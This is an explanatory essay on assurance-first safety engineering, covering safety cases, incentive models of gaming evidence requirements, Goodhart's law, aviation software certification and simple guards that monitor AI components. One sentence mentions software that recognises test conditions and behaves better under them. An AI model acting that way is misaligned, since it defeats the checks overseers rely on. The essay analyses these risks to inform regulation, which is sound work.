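# How assurance-first development shapes which AI systems get built

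## What does it mean to fix the safety evidence before building?

In assurance-first development, engineers first decide what evidence of safety a system must produce, then use that decision to help choose the design. The idea comes from fields where failures can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. Since 2024, AI developers and researchers have borrowed parts of it.

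Writers on the subject mostly ask whether such evidence makes systems safer, and less often study how requiring it affects builders. A company that knows in advance what evidence it must provide has a reason to build something that produces that evidence. The result may be a better system, but it may also be a weaker system that is easy to check, a fundamentally unsafe one with excellent paperwork, or a product that the company has relabelled so that a less strict rule applies.

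### Claim, argument and evidence

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being acceptably safe. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) says this confidence has to rest on beliefs about the system and its surroundings that somebody can defend with reasons. A safety case sets out those reasons in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The definition in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, 2004) ties the case to a particular application and environment, so a case for a machine on a hospital ward does not automatically cover the same machine in a patient's bedroom. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments for other properties, such as security or reliability. An evidence requirement is the rule that sets what a builder must show, by what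 method, to what threshold and to whom.

An infusion pump, for example, feeds liquid medicine into a patient at a controlled rate. Some pumps for painkillers such as morphine have a button that lets the patient request an extra dose, called a bolus. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009) point out in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* that such a pump has to prevent an overdose when the patient presses the button too often, so it needs a dose limit.

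The claim might be that the pump never delivers more than the prescribed maximum in an hour, however often the patient presses the button. The evidence might be a log from a bench test in which engineers pressed the button thousands of times and measured what came out. The argument is the reasoning from the log to the claim. It has to establish that the test covered the ways real patients press buttons, that the measuring equipment was accurate, and that the software on the bench is the software in the shipped pump. Weinstock and Goodenough compare the whole to a trial, where the jury needs a lawyer to explain what the fingerprints prove but has reason to doubt an explanation offered without them.

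The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, uses the same three terms in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), its guidance for manufacturers. The guidance's list of hazards shows how true evidence can fail to support a claim. It attributes an excessive bolus either to the patient, who may forget earlier doses or not wait long enough, or to the pump, whose record of past doses may be corrupt. Pressing a button thousands of times tests the limit against an impatient patient, but it may not show what happens when the record is corrupt.

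Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, have a way to make this precise. Evidence is worth something only if it discriminates between the claim and its opposite, so they compare the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false. One popular measure, which they take from the philosophy of science, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

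Suppose a pump with a sound dose limit passes the button test 99% of the time. If a pump with a faulty limit passes 10% of the time, a pass scores about 0.82, which is strong support for the limit being sound. If the fault is a corrupt record that the test never triggers, the faulty pump also passes 99% of the time, so the score is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend using actual numbers in most cases. Rough judgements of high, medium and low are enough to expose evidence that would have looked the same whether or not the fault was present.

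### Arguing afterwards, and arguing along the way

Builders usually make the product first and then look through their records for material to justify it. Hall and Rapanotti (2009), in *Assurance-driven design in Problem Oriented Engineering*, call this "posit and prove" and criticize it as expensive, because either errors come to light late, when fixing them means redoing finished work, or engineers put more into the product than it needs.

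The National Research Council's committee report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that making the case for a software system's dependability after it is built will not usually be feasible. A few tests reveal a lot about a steel beam, because a beam that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will hold eleven. But a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them. Testing is therefore not enough, and builders will probably also have to analyse the program itself. That is much easier if they chose its structure and language with the analysis in mind. The committee expects builders to consider how easy the case will be to make when they choose features, the architecture and the programming language.

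Graydon, Knight and Strunk (2007) turned this into a method in *Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems*. In assurance based development, the team builds the system and its assurance case together. The case begins as a claim about the whole system with little to support it. For each part of the system, the developers list the candidate designs and consider what evidence each could yield. They use this to choose a design, then add the choice to the argument. The choice usually splits a broad claim into narrower ones, and the developers repeat the process.

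The team could put the dose limit in the pump's main program, alongside the screen, the drug library and the network connection, or in a small separate circuit that counts doses and can cut power to the motor. With the limit in the main program, the team must show that nothing else running on the same processor can disturb the count, and Bishop and colleagues warn that an off-the-shelf component in that position could interfere with the functions around it. The separate circuit runs so little code that the team might verify it formally, meaning prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. If the team picks the circuit, the claim about the dose rests on three narrower claims that each need their own evidence: the circuit registers every dose, its clock keeps time, and the motor stops when the power is cut.

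Graydon and colleagues claim that this approach gives developers confidence that the technologies they pick will support the safety goal, and lets them reserve expensive techniques such as formal verification for the components that need them. The National Science Foundation (2007), which funded the research, emphasised in its grant summary that developers know how a decision affects dependability when they make it, and find problems before these become much harder to address. The FDA cites the 2007 paper in its pump guidance and recommends developing the case in parallel with the device, partly because this may reduce the cost of fixing a finished design that turns out not to be safe enough.

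Graydon and Knight (2009), in *Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development*, later widened the method to cover the project as well as the product. Their "success argument" records why the developers believe the work in progress will meet an acceptable balance of everyone's goals, including time and budget. They used the method to develop control software for a prototype artificial heart pump. That is encouraging, but a case study by a method's inventors mainly shows that a motivated team can follow it. It doesn't show whether the same team would have built worse software without it.

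Hall and Rapanotti's version, assurance-driven design, goes further by having developers settle what justification a design step will need before they look for a step that fits. They write a design problem as W, S ⊢ R, where the developer must find a solution S that meets requirement R in the real-world context W. Every step has a justification, and the argument for the finished system joins all of them. The work is complete when that joint argument convinces the stakeholder who has to accept it.

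How much justification is enough depends on the stakeholder who must accept it. Hall and Rapanotti say that for any half-finished argument there is, in theory, a weakest justification that would just satisfy a given stakeholder. They treat this as a theoretical curiosity, but a builder under commercial pressure may treat it as a target because it is the easiest way to get approval.

In the 2009 paper, Hall and Rapanotti tried the method on the design of a part-time research degree at the Open University, a very different project from a pump, with more than 50 stakeholders to convince. Early on, securing approval took far more effort than outlining the degree, though they thought this greatly reduced the risk that management would reject the programme later. Rapanotti managed the project, so their favourable verdict is a self-assessment.

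A drawback of starting early is that the case will have many gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest that software tools mark each gap with an explicit claim that something is missing, so that nobody mistakes an unfinished argument for a finished one. Automation can also keep the evidence current. *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, checks stated properties, such as a speed never exceeding 120 miles an hour, as part of the software build.

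### What a rule can settle in advance

An evidence requirement has four parts that can be fixed before design begins: the claim, the method, the threshold and the judge. A rule for the pump that fixed all four might require the manufacturer to satisfy the FDA's reviewers that no patient can receive more than the hourly maximum, using a specified bench test with no overdoses in 10,000 trials. Many rules fix only some of these parts, and it matters which ones they leave open.

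The National Research Council wants developers to state the claim explicitly and specify the level of dependability, preferably as a number, but leaves the method to them. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues observe that many medical device standards instead describe the process a manufacturer should follow and give no acceptance criteria for the device itself, so a company can follow the process without anyone having specified how safe the device must be.

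The FDA's pump guidance falls somewhere in between. It names the hazards that the safety case should address, and the FDA judges the case. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and have to justify them. The guidance recommends some methods, including an automated analysis of all the pump's software without running it, but its recommendations are not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach.

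If developers fix a threshold without the safety claim that links it to a hazard, a pass is hard to interpret. Weinstock and Goodenough imagine a requirement that a pump sound its alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. A manufacturer can test this and pass. But the alarm is meant to get a nurse to the pump before the medicine stops, and the requirement does not address whether ten minutes is long enough on a busy ward or whether anyone will hear the alarm.

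How much of the safety evidence to fix in advance probably depends on how well people understand the technology. According to Bishop and colleagues, compliance with accepted standards works well as a justification in stable fields with long experience, but fast-moving fields need explicit claims and freedom in how to support them. Even that advice is hard to apply to AI, because developers find out what a system can do by examining it, whereas engineers of older systems could start from a specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this "capability discovery" and lists it among the features that distinguish AI safety cases from classical ones. A claim fixed before training could easily omit the ability that turns out to be dangerous.

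### Four ways a builder can respond

Researchers on assurance-based development mostly assume that the developer wants a safe system and needs help showing that it is safe. A regulator cannot assume this. A developer facing the same evidence requirement has at least four options.

One result is a better design. The separate dose-limiting circuit is easier to check and probably also safer, since a crash in the main program cannot disable it.

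Another possibility is a verifiable design that does less. A design is verifiable if people can check its relevant properties with acceptable effort and expense. Its capability cost is the performance, speed, money or range of uses that the builder gives up to make it verifiable. A manufacturer might drop the patient's button, which would make the overdose claim easy to support but leave patients waiting for a nurse. Where strong evidence is too expensive, the National Research Council expects builders to limit a system's functions and complexity. It also says that some systems may be impossible to build to the required standard with current technology.

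A builder can also game the requirement by satisfying it with a system that lacks the property the evidence is meant to show. For example, engineers could tune the pump to the exact pattern of presses in the official test. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this raises the chance that a faulty pump passes, so the same certificate carries less information. Safety engineers have a related term, "paper safety", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies to safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

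The remaining option is avoidance, which means changing a product's stated use or category so that a lighter requirement applies. The manufacturer could label the pump for supervised hospital use only, to avoid needing evidence about home patients, while expecting that many patients will use it at home anyway.

These responses can overlap, and outsiders may struggle to tell them apart, since a company that drops a feature may be acting prudently or avoiding a test. Three fields offer evidence on how often each occurs. Aviation has for decades had software rules that specify, before a project begins, what developers must show. US medical device regulation requires very different amounts of evidence for different kinds of device, so researchers can compare what companies do under heavier and lighter requirements. The record in AI is thinner and consists largely of proposals. Feakins and colleagues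 find that AI safety cases have so far mostly been written to justify releasing a system that already exists.

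## Why would an evidence requirement change which design a builder chooses?

Safety evidence costs money, and some designs need far more of it than others. A company that must supply it will compare its options by what is left after paying for the evidence. A simple way to write this is

payoff = value − cost of passing − pL.

Value is what the company expects to earn from the product. The cost of passing covers the tests, analysis, paperwork and delay needed to satisfy the requirement. The last term applies only to gaming, where p is the probability that somebody detects it and L is the resulting loss, including fines, recalls and lost customers.

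### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer could make either a complex infusion pump that adjusts each dose to the patient's breathing or a simple one that counts doses and stops at a limit. The complex pump is worth 100 to the company and the simple one 70 (all figures are invented). With no evidence requirement, the company would build the complex pump. But honest evidence costs 60 for the complex pump, leaving 40, and 15 for the simple one, leaving 55. The requirement therefore makes the simple pump the better choice, and the company gives up capability worth 30.

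The company could also tune the complex pump to the official test, which costs only 20. This pays 80 − pL, where p is the chance of detection and L is the company's loss if it is detected. Gaming the test therefore pays more than building the simple pump if pL is below 25. If L is 250, that means any chance of detection under 10%.

The builder could also try avoidance by relabelling the product. This loses some customers and lowers the value to 65, but passing costs only 5, so relabelling pays 60, more than the simple pump. If better tools cut the cost of honest evidence for the complex pump from 60 to 30, building that pump with honest evidence pays 70 and is the best choice unless pL is below 10.

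| Option | Value | Cost of passing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex pump, honest evidence | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Simple pump, honest evidence | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| Complex pump, gamed evidence | 100 | 20 | 80 − pL |
| Avoidance | 65 | 5 | 60 |
| Complex pump, honest evidence with better tools | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Until the better tools arrive, no penalty will make the company build the complex pump honestly. A heavy fine stops the gaming, but the company then relabels its product. If the regulator blocks that too, the company builds the simple pump. It returns to the complex pump when evidence becomes cheaper. US regulators came close to testing the effect of cheaper approval when they moved some medical devices into a class that requires less evidence.

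Better tools could backfire if they also make gaming cheaper. If the cost of gaming fell from 20 to 5, the company would earn 95 − pL by gaming and would again be tempted to do it whenever pL was below 25.

How well penalties deter also depends heavily on detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a firm that handles personal data. Complying costs the firm 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), while cutting corners risks a fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. With a 15% chance of a breach that the regulator both detects and punishes, the expected loss is 52.5 crore, so the firm complies, as it would at any chance above about 3%. The fine is already large enough, so the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. This is a problem for safety, because a dangerous fault may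 be so rare that a gamed product runs for years before anyone has a reason to investigate.

Builders can also decide not to build or use a product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of AI providers and the firms that buy from them. In the model, audits and fines raise investment in safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption.

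The payoff calculation includes only the company's earnings. Patients might be better off with the simple pump, or they might go without a complex one that would have saved lives.

### Effort moves to what the evidence measures

An evidence requirement can distort a builder's work even when the builder doesn't intend to deceive, although the sum treats gaming as a deliberate choice. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Its main example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

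In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The employer sees a noisy measure of the first task and nothing of the second. The best strength for the incentive on the measured task is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should weaken the incentive for the measured task. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should strengthen it.

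For the pump, the measured task might be passing the bench test for the dose limit, and the unmeasured one might be designing an alarm that a tired nurse will understand. If the same engineers do both, a demanding bench test leaves them less time for the alarm. But if the test leads them to write a clearer specification that also helps with the alarm, it improves their work on both.

Offering no incentive is sometimes best. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a client who can measure whether a home builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the client should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks. A safety regulator often can't assume that, because if a company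 does safety work only when required, removing a requirement won't make it do more.

Two of their other ideas transfer more easily. When performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the right ones. A regulator could likewise ban network connections in the part of the pump that controls doses. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so a pump company could assign the alarm to a separate team whose success doesn't depend on the bench test.

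### Four ways a good measure goes bad

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with a goal once people use the measure as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In regressional Goodhart, the statistical version, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so whoever picks the highest score also picks some good luck. Suppose a manufacturer tests fifty prototypes and submits the one with the highest score. If true quality and luck each account for half the variance in scores, and both follow a bell curve, a prototype that scores ten points above the mean is on average only five points above it in true quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since a statistician can discount high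 scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate but can't make the winning prototype as good as its score.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, short programs may generally have fewer faults than long ones, but a program written in as few lines as possible could be so hard to read that nobody notices its faults.

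Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a measure in a way that changes its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. The pupils' scores rise on two different tests, but a good score on one is now a weaker predictor of how they will do on the other. Software engineers face a similar problem with test coverage, since tests written to reach a coverage target may find fewer faults than engineers would expect from that coverage.

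The adversarial kind involves another party with different aims. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. If a regulator judged pump makers by how many hazards they had found and fixed, a company could list hundreds of trivial ones.

These categories help diagnose a failure, but they don't predict how often one will occur or how much harm it will do. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) partly address the question of harm by proving that it depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Pushing the measure too far is merely useless if huge gaps are very rare, but it can make the real outcome worse if they are common enough. Safety may well fall into the worse category, since a pump can pass every test and still have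 a lethal fault.

### When is real improvement the cheapest way to score well?

If builders will always work towards the evidence, a regulator would want making the product safer to be the easiest way to produce it. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives an exact condition for this. Its example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework, but the condition applies equally to someone building a pump.

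Suppose a regulator scores a company's pump on a bench test and on an analysis of its code. An hour of sound engineering adds two points to each score. An hour spent tuning the pump to the bench test adds three points to that score alone, and an hour spent silencing the analysis tool's warnings without fixing the faults adds three points to the code score alone. If only the bench test counts, tuning adds more points per hour than engineering. If both scores count equally, engineering adds four points an hour and either shortcut adds three, so the company does the engineering, even though each score has a shortcut that raises it faster.

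If the shortcuts instead add five points an hour, the company can match the scores from an hour of engineering with 0.4 hours of tuning and 0.4 hours of silencing warnings, which leaves 0.2 hours to raise its scores further. No weighting of the two scores can then make engineering the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a scoring rule can induce a particular kind of work only if no mix of other work achieves at least the same scores with less total effort. If that condition holds, a weighted sum of the scores with suitable weights is enough to induce it.

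Suppose the regulator added a third kind of evidence, a trial with nurses, and faking it took a separate 0.4 hours. Matching an hour of engineering would then take 1.2 hours of shortcuts, so engineering would be faster. Varied evidence can therefore deter gaming even when each piece is easy to game. This only works if each piece needs its own shortcut, and software that recognizes test conditions and behaves better under them could raise all three scores at once.

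The result assumes that the company wants the highest possible score, and that both the company and the regulator know exactly how the company's work affects the scores. It also covers only rules under which a higher score never hurts. Real approval is often pass or fail, so a company may do no further work once it expects to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who need only a reasonably high chance of passing and may not fully understand the rule or how their work affects the outcome.

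### How strict must a test be to deter bad products?

A company can also submit a product it knows to be bad, run an honest trial and hope to get lucky. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, works out how strict a regulator must be to prevent this. After the regulator announces a test, a company decides whether to pay c for a trial, and receives b if the product is approved. The trial is worth paying for only if the chance of approval is at least c/b. The regulator can therefore keep out companies that know their products are bad by making a bad product's chance of passing smaller than c/b.

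In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms for evidence, this sets an upper limit on the probability of a pass when the safety claim is false, and that limit depends on money.

In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov puts the ceiling at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a new drug's approval.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether a trial requirement deters companies with ineffective drugs depends on how much approval is worth. In its hypothetical example, a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for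 every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs don't work. Cutting an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 0.5% makes its trial unprofitable again.

A single evidence threshold for every product gives the least protection where the rewards are greatest. Bates and colleagues estimate that when the FDA requires two successful trials costing $50 million in total, a company testing a placebo would expect to lose $49 million if approval were worth $1 billion, but gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. They leave out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, which all make testing a placebo less attractive.

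Under Tetenov's rule, making evidence cheaper can also attract more bad products. If the complex pump were the company's only possible product, a trial costing 60 would deter it from submitting a pump it knew to be unsafe as long as such pumps passed less than 60% of the time. If the trial cost 30, they would have to pass less than 30% of the time. Tools that make evidence cheaper therefore also need to make bad products less likely to pass. Similarly, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that testing more claims calls for stricter thresholds to the extent that the extra tests don't add to the cost.

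*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose the size of their own trials. In this model, a very strict evidence threshold also deters good products, especially those with low revenue, such as drugs for rare diseases. A company whose product is worse than the existing ones runs the smallest trial allowed, if it runs one at all, because more data would probably show that the product is worse. A minimum trial size is therefore an important part of the evidence requirement.

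Bates and colleagues assume that companies can't secretly influence the trial's result. If companies can, the threshold has to rise. Michaillat and McCloskey show this in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* for researchers who manipulate their analysis to get a statistically significant result.

A company can also sometimes pass a checklist by mixing models that would each fail it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who can observe an AI service's outputs but can't look inside it. If a rule requires error rates below 10% for each of two groups of users, a model with rates of 4% and 14% fails, and so does one with 14% and 4%. But a company that picks between them at random for each user gets 9% for both groups and passes without improving either model. If the regulator closes this loophole by rejecting any result that such a mixture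 could produce, it also rejects a single model with 9% errors for both groups. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any mixture of failing results also counts as failing.

These approval models start with a finished product and predict whether its owner will submit it. They can be extended to the choice of design, because a company that knows it could not profitably submit a bad product has less reason to develop one. This holds only if the company knows the rule early and trusts that it won't change. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), for example, the regulator publishes the threshold in advance and cannot change it afterwards.

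### What if the builder does not know whether the system is safe?

Tetenov's basic result and the 2022 model by Bates and colleagues both assume that the company knows how good its product is. Singh and colleagues also assume that a provider knows the distribution of results its system will produce. These assumptions are doubtful for drugs and even more doubtful for a new technology whose dangerous abilities may be discovered only after development.

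Tetenov shows that the cost-to-reward rule still works under some uncertainty if the test results follow a bell curve and the company's reward does not grow ever faster as the product gets better. The rule can fail when a company has a small chance of making a very good product that would earn an enormous reward. In his example, a company thinks its product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being excellent. The trial costs 0.5, and approval pays nothing for a harmful product, 1 for a neutral one and 10 for an excellent one. The rule sets the false pass rate for a neutral product at 50%, so a harmful product passes about 16% of the time and an excellent one about 84%. The company expects to gain 0.34 from the trial, but the regulator expects a loss of 0.06. A start-up hoping for a breakthrough may be in a similar position.

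*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the company has private beliefs about its product instead of knowing the truth. If approval brings a reward R, a company that is not willing to lose money on average will pay C for a trial only if it thinks the chance of approval is at least C/R. If bad products pass at most a fraction τ of the time, then at most a fraction τR/C of approvals are mistaken. Setting τ to a quarter of C/R therefore ensures that at most 25% of approvals are mistaken.

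That calculation depends on the company's beliefs being accurate. Even when they aren't, Bates and colleagues show that either mistaken approvals are limited or the companies are losing money as a group. They find this reassuring for the drug industry, which remains profitable, but it is less reassuring for an industry whose investors will fund years of losses.

The results about effort depend less on understanding the system. Engineers can chase a test score without knowing how safe the product is, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about neglected tasks still applies. Their remedy of a fixed payment is harder to use, because the client has to know which unmeasured work is valuable before asking for it. Likewise, Kleinberg and Raghavan's regulator can reward sound engineering over shortcuts only if it can tell them apart, and perhaps nobody can do that for a poorly understood system.

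Overconfidence also weakens penalties, since a fine for gaming deters only a builder who suspects that its evidence is hollow. Suppose better tools have made honest evidence for the complex pump cheaper, and exposure would cost the company 300. A company that sees a 10% chance of exposure expects to lose 30 and pays for honest evidence. An overconfident company that sees a 3% chance expects to lose only 9, which is just low enough for it to take the shortcut.

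## Has aviation certification made aircraft software simpler, and weaker?

Developers of airliner software know before they start what evidence the regulator will expect. This favours fixed, traceable code and small supervising components, and has so far kept machine learning to less critical functions. It is less clear whether it has also made the software weaker. The most detailed comparison involves a system for avoiding mid-air collisions, and it provides evidence on both sides.

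### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is a set of guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that an international committee wrote the guidelines, and that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept them as a way to show that software meets their rules.

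Developers first work out what would happen if the software failed. The severity of that failure sets the software's level, from A, where it could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. The most critical software has 71 objectives, according to Rushby (2015) in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Suppose a manufacturer wants a warning when an aircraft has less than 30 minutes of fuel left. Engineers turn this into detailed software requirements, then a design, then code, and record which part of each step came from which part of the one before. Reviewers follow these links down to check that the code implements the warning, and back up to check that all the code serves some requirement, which helps them spot leftovers such as a debugging feature. Engineers also write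 tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, they use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code's logical conditions.

One objective is that the requirements themselves should be verifiable. Rushby interprets this as a way to increase confidence in the other checks. The objective also disadvantages some functions before anyone writes code. For example, people can easily recognise a runway in a photograph but would struggle to write a checkable definition of what one looks like.

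Builders may use methods other than those in DO-178C if they can justify them. Rushby points out that justifying them is difficult because DO-178C doesn't explain why its own methods provide enough assurance. Someone with an unusual design therefore has to match unstated reasoning, which someone with a familiar design can avoid by following the guidelines.

Aircraft software has a very good safety record. When Rushby wrote in 2015, investigators had traced no serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements for it. This record fits the view that requiring strict evidence works, but it doesn't show how much is due to the guidelines and how much to careful companies. It also doesn't cover useful functions that companies decided not to build.

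### Designs that become expensive

Unnecessary code is one source of expense. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that builders have to show that any code that doesn't come from the requirements can do no unacceptable harm. If a program needs only trigonometric functions but engineers install a whole mathematics library, they need evidence for the rest of the library too. Leaving out the unused functions makes the software simpler without making it weaker.

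Unpredictable timing is also a problem. A collision warning is useless if it arrives too late, so engineers need to know the longest time the software can take. A program that is usually very fast but occasionally slow may be harder to certify than one that always takes a moderate amount of time.

Machine learning poses a more fundamental problem. A neural network calculates its output using weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Bezzecchi and colleagues at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace explain that people can't interpret these weights, so they can't trace a particular weight to a particular requirement. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because every neuron takes some part in processing every input. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage whether the network is good or bad.

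A neural network whose weights no longer change can normally satisfy DO-178C's assumption that software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The difficulty is in showing that the network's behaviour meets the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) instead attributes the problem to a conflict with the assumption of determinism.

A network that keeps learning in service is even harder to certify, because the evidence describes the version that engineers tested. EASA doesn't currently allow such learning in certified systems. It told the aviation training press that it expects developers to train models offline and release updates through a controlled, documented process (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). The FAA's first approvals will also be for models that stay fixed after release. A certified aircraft system therefore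 can't adapt by itself to a new airport or a worn sensor, even if that would improve its performance.

### Why can't more testing replace understanding?

Bloomfield and Rushby show why lengthy testing can't replace analysis for the most critical functions, even when a learned system is hard to analyse. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the service life of an aircraft type. That life can include a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the system can have at most around one such failure per billion hours.

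If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Testing alone would therefore need to last about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years, to give even those odds of a billion more hours without failure. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take over a century.

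Understanding the system greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose conventional evidence has made engineers 95% confident that the software has no dangerous faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours without a failure then make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the manufacturer might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, which is feasible, and the first year's experience then supports confidence in the larger fleet in the second year.

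A learned component may not qualify for this shortcut, because nobody understands it well enough to justify the initial 95%. It would then need far more testing than designs that are easier to analyse.

### Trusting the guard instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making safety depend as little as possible on the AI by surrounding it with simpler components, or guards, that check what it does and intervene when necessary. The separate circuit that limits doses in an infusion pump works the same way.

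Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An AI system flies it, a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. Engineers can verify both conventional systems by established methods. They don't need to understand how the AI chooses its route, so the AI can be as complex as they like. The argument covers only the boundary, though, and a drone could stay inside the airspace and still hit another drone.

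This architecture simplifies the part that needs the strongest evidence without necessarily making the whole system less capable. But a guard can fail, as can the emergency action it triggers, and a guard can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Nuclear power stations reduce this last problem with an intermediate layer. The normal control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits so that disruptive and expensive shutdowns are rarer, and a third, with the strongest assurance, shuts it down if necessary.

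This approach is harder to apply when the guard has to perceive the world. A self-driving car's guard might check each planned movement against a map of nearby people and vehicles. If an AI system draws the map and misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a movement that hits them. A conventional emergency braking system doesn't depend on that map, but it is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems had some effect on rear-end collisions and none on sideways collisions at junctions. A more sophisticated guard could detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly, but it would probably need machine learning, and its builders would then have to assure that machine-learned component too.

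Detecting an object isn't enough to avoid hitting it. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its system repeatedly reclassified her, from a vehicle to something else and eventually a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path.

A builder could add a second, differently designed perception system. If each failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million uses. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive, because some scenes are hard for any system and nobody can feasibly test whether the failures are independent. They suggest layers like those in a nuclear plant, with an AI driver, a separate AI safety system and a conventional emergency backup. The backup would still be crude, but it would intervene less often.

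Builders can also change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own track or rails instead of sharing the road, which would remove the need for sophisticated AI perception. The bus would be less capable, though, because it could no longer go wherever there is a road.

### The collision-avoidance table that was too big

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is designed to replace the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, which often gives false alerts. Its engineers used a computer to work out in advance the best advice for a vast number of possible encounters, and stored the results in tables. A version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that there is no conflict.

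A table is very easy to verify because the same encounter always leads to the same entry, but it takes up a lot of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues say in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that the original calculations fill hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers shrank the table for horizontal turns by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

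Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the tables. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a set of 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen found that networks performed as well as the original table in simulated encounters, and concluded that they would let the system run on existing aircraft computers.

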